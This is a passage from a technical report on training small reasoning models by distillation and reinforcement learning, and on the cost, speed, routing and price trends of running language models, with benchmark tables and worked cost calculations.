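The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics, but less than nine points above chance on GPQA, which depends more on stored knowledge. The 32B student reached 91% of R1's AIME score with under 5% of its total parameters. It needs much less memory than R1 but only slightly less computation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while the dense student uses all 32 billion.

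The 70B Llama student scored slightly lower than the 32B Qwen student on AIME and Codeforces, so the choice of starting model can matter more than a doubling in size.

### Which method suits a small model

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without a teacher model. They trained a 32B Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled Qwen model of the same size scored 25.6, 7.1 and 17.0 points higher.

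DeepSeek had even less success with smaller models. Early in the project, it tried reinforcement learning on a dense 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they became repetitive but no more accurate. Guo and colleagues concluded that the method depends heavily on the starting model's capacity.

Small models are often said to explore poorly but imitate well. The advantage formula suggests why. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success to learn from. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is only 15%, and most of the computation is wasted. In distillation, the student doesn't have to find the solution because the teacher has already found it.

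However, some small models do learn by reinforcement. Guo and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen mathematics model this way, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. They chose a model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning models, so that it could not have learned those models' style of reasoning from its training data. The 7B model that failed had about as many parameters, so knowledge of the subject probably matters as well as size.

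Reinforcement learning also works much better on a small model that has already been through distillation. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (Kim, Cho and Han, 2026) lists results for ProRL, a project that applied prolonged reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. Its score rose from 28.9% to 48.1% on AIME 2024 and from 32.9% to 41.7% on GPQA. The model could already solve enough problems to learn from its successes. The poor results with small base models are therefore better evidence that the starting model matters than that small models can't benefit from reinforcement learning.

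The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distilling the 32B student took little compute because DeepSeek had already trained R1, and Guo and colleagues expected that going beyond existing capabilities would still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning. Once a strong model exists, though, distillation can quickly pass its abilities to other models, including those of other companies.

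### When the teacher is too strong

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often do not learn best from the strongest teacher model. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. A reasoning model wrote one set, which had long solutions with second thoughts and corrections. An ordinary model of the same size as the reasoning model wrote the other set, which had short solutions. They averaged each fine-tuned model's scores on five mathematics tests.

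| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |

In both model families, the effect reversed somewhere between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also found that the tokens training had made much more likely were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". A small student model may learn to sound as if it is reconsidering without getting better at finding its mistakes.

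The evidence that a *larger* teacher is worse for small students is weaker. When Li and colleagues compared a 72B teacher with a 3B one, the 0.5B student scored 3.5 points higher with the smaller teacher, but both 3B students scored slightly higher with the larger one.

These results seem to conflict with DeepSeek's, since its 1.5B student learned from R1's long solutions and did well. The amount of data probably explains the difference. DeepSeek used over a hundred times as many samples as Li and colleagues, who used 7,500 problems. Kim and colleagues cite research that found a "performance valley" in distillation for reasoning between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, a range that includes Li and colleagues' dataset. Li and colleagues also cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens, which may have hurt students that had learned to write at length. Their finding is best read as a warning about training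 small students on small datasets.

Mix Distillation trains the student on both long and short solutions. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3B Qwen student averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. A similar mixture of solutions from large and small teachers gave 45.8.

### Fitting the data to the student

Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud went further in matching training data to the student, a 4B Qwen model. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and trained on 448,000 samples covering mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following. They filtered out solutions that were too long, repetitive or incomplete, but did not list a check for correct answers, so some wrong solutions may have remained.

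The researchers changed the order in which the student model saw the teacher model's solutions. The teacher generated these at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Low-temperature solutions were alike, and the student learned them quickly. High-temperature solutions were more varied and harder to learn, but the student learned more from them. In a trial with mathematics problems, the student scored 78.9% on AIME 2025 after training on 100,000 high-temperature solutions. It scored 81.3% after training on 50,000 low-temperature solutions and then 50,000 high-temperature ones.

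Yan and colleagues also favoured solutions with many sentences that the teacher was much more likely to write than the student was. These solutions give the student more to learn and are less likely to reinforce tokens to which it already assigns too high a probability. In a separate trial with 50,000 solutions, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 76.1% to 79.2%.

In the final stage, the student began each solution and the teacher finished it. Yan and colleagues had noticed that the student's reasoning often wandered when it worked alone, even on problems from its own training set. Out of 50,000 attempts, 15,000 were still unfinished at one and a half times the length of the teacher's solution. The researchers cut these attempts at a random point in their second half, and the teacher continued from there.

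| Training stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 35.1% | 62.5% |
| After low-temperature solutions | 74.0% | 50.6% | 67.7% |
| After high-temperature solutions | 83.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| After jointly written solutions | 83.3% | 67.5% | 68.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first two stages. The finished model, DASD-4B-Thinking, also scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench v5, an earlier set of problems. Qwen3-32B, which is eight times larger, scored 65.7%.

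On AIME 2024, it scored 88.5%, slightly above the 87.3% that OpenAI reported for o3-mini at high effort. That is remarkable for a model with 4 billion parameters, even though the problems had been public for well over a year. On GPQA, it scored 68.4%, well below o3-mini's 77.0%. It could use up to 102,400 tokens on each AIME problem, so its answers may have been slow.

The recipe improves less on the best existing methods than on its starting model. Qwen's own 4B reasoning model had already scored 81.3% on AIME 2025, two points below the model trained with this recipe. The gain in coding was larger, at 12 points on LiveCodeBench v6.

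Yan and colleagues then trained a mixture-of-experts student, with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, on the same low-temperature solutions. It scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 and 72.8% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 74.0% and 50.6% for the 4B student at the same stage. The larger student does less arithmetic per token than the 4B model, so its extra stored parameters probably helped, though it may also have been stronger to begin with.

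### Learning from the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation goes further in letting the student practise on its own text. The student writes the whole attempt, and researchers use the teacher to score every token in it:

loss = Σₜ log [p_student(yₜ) / p_teacher(yₜ)]

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 6%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Training makes such tokens less likely. As in reinforcement learning, the student gets feedback on its own mistakes, but it gets a score for each token instead of one score for thousands of tokens. But the method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and the standard version needs a teacher and student that divide text into the same tokens.

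Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* that a student model can copy its teacher's wording, format or length without solving more problems. Their method makes a trial update, has the updated student attempt some problems, and calculates which of the teacher's token-by-token corrections helped. It then undoes the trial and repeats the update, giving more weight to the helpful corrections and less to the others. A weight can turn negative, which pushes the student away from the teacher.

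With a 30B teacher, this method raised a 1.7B student's average on six mathematics benchmarks by 6.5 percentage points over the best alternative, and a 4B student's by 2.5 points. All methods generated the same number of training answers, but the new one needs more computation per update, so the comparison doesn't show that it works best for a fixed amount of computation.

By 2026, distillation and reinforcement learning were less of an either-or choice because they could be combined. The teacher model provides detailed feedback, and an automatic check determines which parts of it the small model learns from.

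### A student that passed its teacher

Kim and colleagues claim that a student model with 3 billion active parameters can beat DeepSeek-R1, one of its two teachers. The other teacher was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over two rounds, each teacher solved a problem, read the other's solution and wrote an improved one. The share of correct mathematics solutions rose from 64.1% to 83.5%.

Two smaller models then graded every step of every solution. An algorithm built a new solution by choosing among the teachers' steps, with a weight of 0.7 on the quality of each step and 0.3 on how well it followed from the one before. Combining steps this way produced correct solutions for 528 of the 2,694 problems that had an incorrect one. The researchers trained student models on 50,000 examples, using pairs of better and worse solutions and giving more weight to pairs that differed more in quality.

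| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B before training | 80.4% | 70.9% | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B after training | 82.5% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

The student finished ahead of R1 on mathematics and code, but it was already ahead on mathematics before this training. The training added about two points on each AIME paper, less than one problem out of 30. On LiveCodeBench, it moved the student from just behind R1 to just ahead, but Guo and colleagues reported 65.9% for R1 on a slightly different period of the same benchmark, which would make it a tie. On GPQA, the student stayed more than four points behind R1.

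The experiment is more informative about very small students. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model went from 22.0% to 35.1% on AIME 2025, and the largest part of the gain, 7.1 points, came from letting the teachers correct each other. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same stitched solutions got it to 33.4%, so most of the gain came from better data rather than the more elaborate training method. ProRL had brought the same starting model to 33.3% with reinforcement learning, and its GPQA score was slightly higher than Kim and colleagues' (41.7% against 39.7%).

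Training the 1.5B student took only the equivalent of 8.8 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. That figure excludes the computing time used by two large models to write, review and rewrite the solutions, which may well have been greater.

### How far the training carries

Most of these experiments measure success on competition mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and training problems are plentiful. In *Probing to Refine*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that distilled models often learn patterns that break when a question changes slightly. A model may work out that 5 − 2 = 3 but fail when asked which number minus 2 equals 3. Distilled models lost more accuracy than their teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on reworked versions of standard test questions. But Gemini helped write those questions, which may have given it an advantage.

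Tan and colleagues trained student models to answer such variations, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. A 7B student trained this way beat the best earlier distillation methods by an average of 6% across 12 datasets. Some of the weakness therefore seems to come from the training data, and better data can reduce it.

Woodward and colleagues tested how well training carries over within a narrow scientific field. They used language models to write thousands of problems in quantum field theory, the branch of physics that describes particles and forces. Each answer had to be a Python function, and a program checked that its outputs on several inputs matched those of the reference solution to within a millionth. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on the easy problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on correct solutions from a 30B Qwen model.

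Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on new easy problems from 39.4% to 54.1%, and on medium ones, which it had not trained on, from 26.7% to 43.2%. Fine-tuning also helped, but mainly on synthetic problems like those in the training set. The difference was clear on problems written by people:

| Test | Gain from reinforcement learning | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and lecture problems | 5.6 points | 1.3 points |
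| Problems adapted from research papers | 5.9 points | 0.4 points |
| TPBench, a private physics benchmark | 5.7 points | 3.3 points |

This is the opposite of DeepSeek's result with the 32B base model, probably because this student had already learned to reason from R1 and needed practice at physics more than examples of reasoning. The similar gains on all three tests suggest that contamination wasn't responsible, since TPBench's problems are not public. But the study covers only one student and one teacher, and a better-matched teacher might have narrowed the gap.

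On the hard problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 0.3% to 1.2%. Woodward and colleagues also tried it on Qwen's 4B reasoning model but could not improve the model's performance. They suspect that Qwen had already optimised this small model so heavily that it could not specialise in physics without losing some of its general reasoning ability.

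## Inference experiments: trading reasoning length against model size, cost and delay

After training, the main way to improve a small model's answers is to let it write more before answering. The extra tokens cost money and add delay, so whether the small model is still better value than a larger one depends on how many it needs.

### Why longer reasoning helps, and why the gain levels off

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. A hard problem may need more than that, and writing out intermediate steps spreads the work over many tokens. It also gives the model a chance to detect its mistakes.

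Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a small model gets each step right 95% of the time. It solves the whole problem 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A larger model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves it 82% of the time. If the small model rereads its work and fixes half of its errors, its success rate rises to 78%. If it rereads again and fixes half of the remaining errors, its success rate rises to 88%, which is higher than the larger model's, but it writes perhaps three times as many tokens.

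A third rereading would add only six points, compared with 18 for the first. Gains level off sooner in real models, because rereading can't supply a fact the model never stored. A model that is bad at recognising errors may also replace a correct step with a wrong one.

Gains from repeated attempts also level off. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it. Each doubling of runs tended to add fewer newly solved problems, and Epoch AI estimated that the share solved would never reach 50%. Including runs from other models raised it to 57%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these figures are out of date, but they show that extra attempts mostly help with problems a model can already solve some of the time.

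### How long the customer waits

The wait for an answer has two parts:

waiting time ≈ time to first token + tokens written / generation speed

The time to first token includes any wait in a queue and the time taken to process the question. The chip processes the question quickly because it can handle all the input tokens at once, but it generates output more slowly because each token depends on the ones before it.

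*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 commercial services that run the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The median time to first token was between 0.18 and 0.36 seconds, while generation speed ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second. At those speeds, generating 10,000 tokens takes about 3 to 40 seconds, so the time to first token adds little to the wait. The hardware and software behind a model can therefore affect the wait as much as its size does.

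A reasoning model's first token is usually part of its hidden reasoning. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure the delay that matters to the customer, the time to the first *visible* token, which can appear tens of seconds later.

### Active parameters and batching

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which normally takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with fewer active parameters therefore generates tokens faster. It is also cheaper to run, because a server costs about the same per second however many tokens it produces. Wani and colleagues estimate that their eight-chip server costs 38 cents a minute, assuming it stays busy for five years. They ran two Gemma models on it, and at that rate a million tokens cost about 7 cents for the model with 4 billion active parameters and 19 cents for the one with 31 billion.

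Providers save far more by batching, which means writing the next token of many customers' answers in the same step. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, describe the memory traffic for each token as:

memory read per token = W / n + K

W is the size of the active parameters, n is the number of requests in the batch, and K is the stored record of one request's text so far. Each read of W serves the whole batch, but each request has its own K, which grows as the answer gets longer. Long reasoning therefore benefits less from batching than short answers do.

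Aun and colleagues calculated that when one workstation card runs a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, serving 70 requests at once instead of one cuts the cost per token by a factor of 22.5. Each step then produces 70 tokens instead of one and takes 70 / 22.5, or about 3.1, times as long, so each customer gets text at about a third of the speed. This tradeoff probably explains part of the sixfold difference between OpenAI's cheapest and fastest classes of service for GPT-6.2 Astra.

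A provider that guarantees a certain speed has to leave capacity unused. Aun and colleagues guaranteed customers a token every 50 milliseconds. Their cards always met this limit when the promised speeds added up to 31% of the cards' total output, met it 82% of the time at 43%, and never met it at 57% or above.

Mixture-of-experts models lose some of their advantage over dense models in large batches. In gpt-oss-20b, each token uses 4 of 32 "experts", or one eighth of them. Different requests use different experts, so the chance that a batch of n requests leaves a given expert unused is about (7/8)ⁿ. That is 88% for one request, 34% for eight and practically zero for 64. Aun and colleagues found that the model read 4.1 gigabytes of parameters per step for one request and 13.2 gigabytes for 64. Batching therefore cut the amount read per request about 20-fold, compared with 64-fold for a dense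 model. The mixture-of-experts model still does less arithmetic per token at any batch size.

### The break-even point

Suppose a large model costs $10 per million output tokens and generates 50 tokens a second, while a small model costs $1 per million and generates 150 tokens a second. If the large model needs 4,000 tokens to answer a short question, the answer takes 80 seconds and costs 4 cents, ignoring the small cost of input.

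The small model costs a tenth as much per token as the large one and generates tokens three times as fast. When the large model writes 4,000 tokens, the small model is slower if it writes more than 12,000 and stops being cheaper at 40,000. Between those lengths, it is cheaper but slower.

Real prices can also differ by more than speeds. GPT-6 Astra launched at five times the output price of Claude Sonnet 5, but Artificial Analysis measured Sonnet at only one and a half times Astra's speed, 79 tokens a second compared with 52. Sonnet can therefore write up to five times as many tokens as Astra without costing more, but it takes longer if it writes more than one and a half times as many.

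### Dollars per correct answer

The break-even calculation treats all answers as equally good. Gao and colleagues take wrong answers into account by dividing by accuracy:

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per answer / accuracy

The table applies this to the two invented models, with the small one at three effort levels:

| Model | Tokens | Cost | Time | Correct | Cost per correct answer |
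|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, low effort | 8,000 | $0.008 | 53 s | 45% | $0.018 |
| Small, medium effort | 20,000 | $0.020 | 133 s | 60% | $0.033 |
| Small, high effort | 40,000 | $0.040 | 267 s | 66% | $0.061 |
| Large | 4,000 | $0.040 | 80 s | 90% | $0.044 |

At high effort, the small model costs as much per answer as the large one, but nearly 40% more per correct answer. If the small model's accuracy were 60%, its break-even point would fall from 10 times as many tokens as the large model uses to 6.7 times (10 × 60 / 90).

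If someone can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, this measure is the average amount spent to get a correct answer, provided that each attempt has the same chance of success. That condition often isn't met, because a model that lacks a necessary fact will fail every time.

Cost per correct answer also makes low effort look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of wrong answers. A program that guessed at random on GPQA Diamond would get 25% right for almost nothing, so its cost per correct answer would be lower than any model's. At medium effort, the small model in the table saves 2 cents per question compared with the large model but gives 30 more wrong answers per hundred. The large model is therefore cheaper if correcting a wrong answer costs more than about 7 cents, which is very little for work that a person has to check.

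Gao and colleagues found that a correct answer cost between 0.6 and 3 cents across the 19 services running gpt-oss-120b, and that accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. Six of the services stored the model's parameters less precisely, which saves memory and time, and they scored an average of nine points lower on AIME than the 13 full-precision services. A small open model may therefore not reach its published score on the cheapest service that sells it.

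Published price comparisons can also mislead because they often assume three input tokens for every output token. That ratio suits a chatbot, but for reasoning work Gao and colleagues assume five output tokens for every input token. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates of $2 and $10, the average price per million tokens is $4 on the first assumption and $8.67 on the second. They ranked 78 services for each kind of work, and only four appeared in both top-ten lists. Expensive models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked highest for reasoning because their accuracy outweighed their price. The rankings depend partly on the weights Gao and colleagues gave to speed, price and quality.

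### Where extra reasoning pays

Whether a model should reason at length depends on the task. Wani and colleagues measured this with what they call the Token Economy Score:

score = accuracy gain in percentage points / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

If reasoning adds five points and uses five times as many tokens, the score is 1, which the study treats as break-even. The study covers 151 runs on seven benchmarks. Most comparisons are between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning version from the same family. Google's Gemini models had no such version, so they were compared with the best non-reasoning model available.

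Reasoning gave the highest returns on AIME 2025. The average score was also above 1 on LiveCodeBench and on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. It was low on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialist fields, fell in between, with small positive returns.

Wani and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task matters more than its difficulty. In a mathematics problem, each step depends on earlier ones, so catching an early error can prevent a wrong answer. Answering a mainly factual question involves less working out. This fits o3-mini's results, which were strong in mathematics and weak on short factual questions.

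But non-reasoning models already do well on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so reasoning has little room to improve their scores, regardless of the type of question. Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence that knowledge is the limit, since models had plenty of room to improve there and still gained little for the tokens they used. The break-even value is also only a convention, as Wani and colleagues acknowledge, and one percentage point may be worth far more to a hospital than to a shop.

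They also looked at the effect of raising the effort setting of a model that was already reasoning. The token increase in the table is calculated from their figures.

| Model and change in effort | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | AIME 2025 | +2.3 points | about 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | MMLU-Pro | +1.5 points | about 5.9 times |
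| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | LiveCodeBench | −0.5 points | about 3.3 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond | −1.7 points | about 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam | +2.4 points | about 1.6 times |

Wani and colleagues interpret the two declines as overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct answer. The evidence for that is weak. A drop of 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198, which could easily be chance. The gain on AIME is less than one problem out of 30. The results do show that much longer reasoning improved scores very little once a model was already at medium or high effort. Wani and colleagues recommend starting there and raising the setting only if a test on one's own tasks justifies the expense.

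### What a task costs in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The mix of benchmarks changes several times a year, so scores and costs from different versions aren't comparable.

In November 2026, OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model of two months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Sol cost about 15% as much per task. Most of the saving comes from Sol's token price, which is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. The remaining saving suggests that Sol also used about a quarter fewer tokens, although differences in cached input may account for some of it.

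The match applies to the overall score. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it left out key facts when answering questions about code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scored within half a point of the new GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of real programming tasks, at about a fifth of the cost.

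Anthropic's middle tier has gone the other way at maximum effort. Twice in 2026, a Sonnet model with cheaper tokens cost more per task than the Opus model above it, and scored lower:

| Date | Model | Output price per million tokens | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $15 | 53 | $2.29 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 56 | $1.97 |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 56 | $7.60 |
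| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 58 | $5.98 |

The June costs come from The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, which quotes Artificial Analysis and uses Sonnet's regular price, not its introductory discount. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) attributes the expense to the model writing about 40% more tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and taking around three times as many turns on agent tasks. The September costs come from ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Sonnet 5.5」発表、一部でOpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」上回る* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

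Sonnet 5.5 passes both break-even points, for cost and for delay. ASCII.jp reports that it wrote about 193,000 tokens per task, roughly seven times as many as GPT-6 Astra. Although its price per output token was a fifth of Astra's, its output cost about 40% more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the model as at least 30% faster than Sonnet 5, which would make it about twice as fast as Astra. At that speed, 193,000 tokens would take around half an hour, compared with nine minutes for Astra's shorter output. Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 to Astra's 53, so the extra tokens may have helped.

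Output explains only about $1.93 of Sonnet 5.5's $7.60. Most of the rest is presumably repeated input from agent tasks.

Sonnet 5.5 is a good deal at its default effort settings, which are medium in Anthropic's apps and high for developers, but a poor one at the maximum, which few customers need to pay for. Anthropic found that it costs up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5, and Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (2026) notes that it is cheaper than Opus 5.5 at lower effort settings.

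Artificial Analysis compared size with effort more directly in July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three tiers. At maximum effort, Sol, the largest, cost $1.04 per task, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. Terra, the middle-sized model, cost about half as much, and Luna, the smallest, about a fifth. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that Terra was not the best choice at any effort level, at least at July's prices, because either Luna or Sol, at some setting, scored higher for the same money or as high for less.

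Long reasoning can be very cheap when the price per token is low enough. In a chart that Willison described in August, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash had the cheapest strong result, scoring 50 at maximum effort for about 2.8 cents per task. Models with similar scores cost around ten times as much.

Newer models also tend to need fewer tokens for a given score. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million, according to Epoch AI figures reported in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). At $4.40 per million tokens, o4-mini's output cost about $189, so GPT-5.2 was cheaper if its tokens cost less than about $38 per million. The comparison combines the effect of a larger model with eight months of progress in training, so it can't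 isolate how much reasoning the larger size saves.

### Routing

A customer doesn't have to choose one model for everything. Routing sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. The simplest version lets the small model try every question and passes on the answers that fail a check:

average cost = cost of small model + share passed on × cost of large model

At low effort, the small model from the earlier table costs 0.8 cents per question and gets 45% right. If the check is free and perfect, only the other 55% go to the large model, and the average cost is 0.8 + 0.55 × 4 = 3 cents, a quarter less than using the large model for everything. If the large model can solve everything the small one can, accuracy stays at 90%. However, the average wait rises from 80 to 97 seconds, and questions sent to the large model take 133 seconds because both models have to work on them.

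If the check wrongly accepts a fifth of the small model's mistakes, the cost falls further, to about 2.6 cents, but accuracy drops to 81%, so comparing costs alone would favor the worse check. Routing therefore works best where checking is cheap and reliable, as with code that has good tests. A router can also sort questions before any model tries them, which avoids waiting for two models in turn but means judging difficulty from the question alone.

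An agent can choose which model to use, and whether to use reasoning, at each step. Meta sells its Muse Ember model for 10 cents per million input tokens, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes it as meant for repetitive work while a bigger model plans. Muse Ember scores 36 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Wani and colleagues suggest using reasoning for planning, calculation, coding and checking, and leaving it out when an agent is only looking something up or formatting text.

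They also warn that one model's output becomes another's input. If ten steps each leave 5,000 tokens in a shared history, the model reads 225,000 extra tokens in total. Those tokens cost $1.80 at GPT-6.2 Astra's full price, or 9 cents if they are all cached. A small model that writes at length can therefore make the large model that reads its output more expensive to run, unless the small model passes on only a short summary.

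Routing also requires knowing which models can substitute for each other, and a general benchmark may not show this. Aun and colleagues tested the four models on their cards with 199 MMLU-Pro questions. The test identified the weakest model, which scored 43.7%, but couldn't reliably rank the quality classes of the other three, which scored between 62.8% and 71.9%. They concluded that operators should test models on the task in question to decide which are interchangeable.

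## Price records: how fast the cost of a given score has fallen

GPT-5.6 Luna launched at a higher price than o3-mini, but it was a much better model, so whether AI became cheaper between the two launches depends on what one holds fixed. Three recent studies differ on this. Roodman, working with Emberson for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score (*The plunging price of thought*, 2026). Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a benchmark on different models at different dates, allowing for the models' scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks list prices per token across the whole market, allowing for the capability of the models on sale.

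The two headline results look incompatible. Roodman and Emberson find that cost falls 13-fold a year, while Zhu finds that price falls by about 40% a year, which is less than twofold.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman and Emberson used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, a set of mock AIME exams and chess puzzles. For each date, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, effort setting and token budget that reached a given score.

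A token budget is a limit on how many tokens a model may write per question. Researchers can simulate one from the record of an ordinary run by counting every answer that ran past the limit as unfinished. Suppose that a model with no limit gets 170 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right, and that 161 of those answers took 8,000 tokens or fewer. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it would have scored 81% instead of 86%, and nobody would have paid for tokens past the limit. Without the simulation, a researcher would have to use the price of the 86% score for an 81% score, which is too high. The simulated score may still be too low, since a model told about the limit might have written shorter answers.

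The cost of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall at 39–43% a quarter for game puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50–52% for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year). Roodman and Bye apply the 13-fold rate to the past five years, but their measurements start in 2023 and the evidence for the earlier years is coarser.

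According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the cost of a given score on FrontierMath barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped steeply in mid-2026, while the cost on the mock AIME papers fell much more steadily.

When a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly on a log scale between those two points, the score becomes about 350 times cheaper over the two years, compared with 169 times at a constant 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

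This slowdown depends on how long ago a model first reached each score, and it isn't a sign that progress in general is slowing. The price of a score first reached in late 2026 would again fall quickly at first.

### From 30 cents to 0.04 cents

In the study's most striking example, Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna later did so for 0.04 cents. They report this as a 725-fold drop in price (the rounded prices give 750).

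The 75% is apparently not an ordinary GPQA score. Tom's Hardware gives the threshold as 81.25%, and the two figures agree exactly if the 75% includes a correction for guessing. A model that knows the answer to 75% of four-option questions and guesses the rest gets a quarter of its guesses right:

raw score = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.8125

A raw score of 81.25% gives a corrected score of (0.8125 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.75. Developers publish raw scores, so the comparison is between models that get about 81% of the questions right.

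The example also seems to have the wrong date. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the month. But OpenAI released o3-mini that day, and the full o3 came out on 16 April. The score suggests the model was o3. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 scored 83.3%, above the threshold, while the published figures for o3-mini are 77.0% and 79.7%, below it. The cost also makes o3-mini unlikely, because at $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents would buy about 68,000 tokens, far more than a multiple-choice question normally takes.

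If the model was o3, the drop took about 15 months instead of nearly 18, and the yearly rate would be about 190-fold instead of 80-fold. The mistake may affect only the summary. If it is also in the underlying data, the GPQA series starts too early and the true fall was a little faster than the study's estimate.

Luna's figure of 0.04 cents probably reflects the price cut at the end of July 2026. At the launch price of $6 per million output tokens, 0.04 cents buys at most 67 tokens, and fewer after paying for the question's input tokens. At the later price of $1.20, it buys up to 333. If Roodman and Bye used the later price, a factor of five came from a single price cut on an unchanged model, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 145.

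Either way, the price in this example fell unusually fast. With the slowdown that Roodman and Emberson found, a new score would typically become about 140 times cheaper to reach in 18 months.

### Algorithms, hardware and competition

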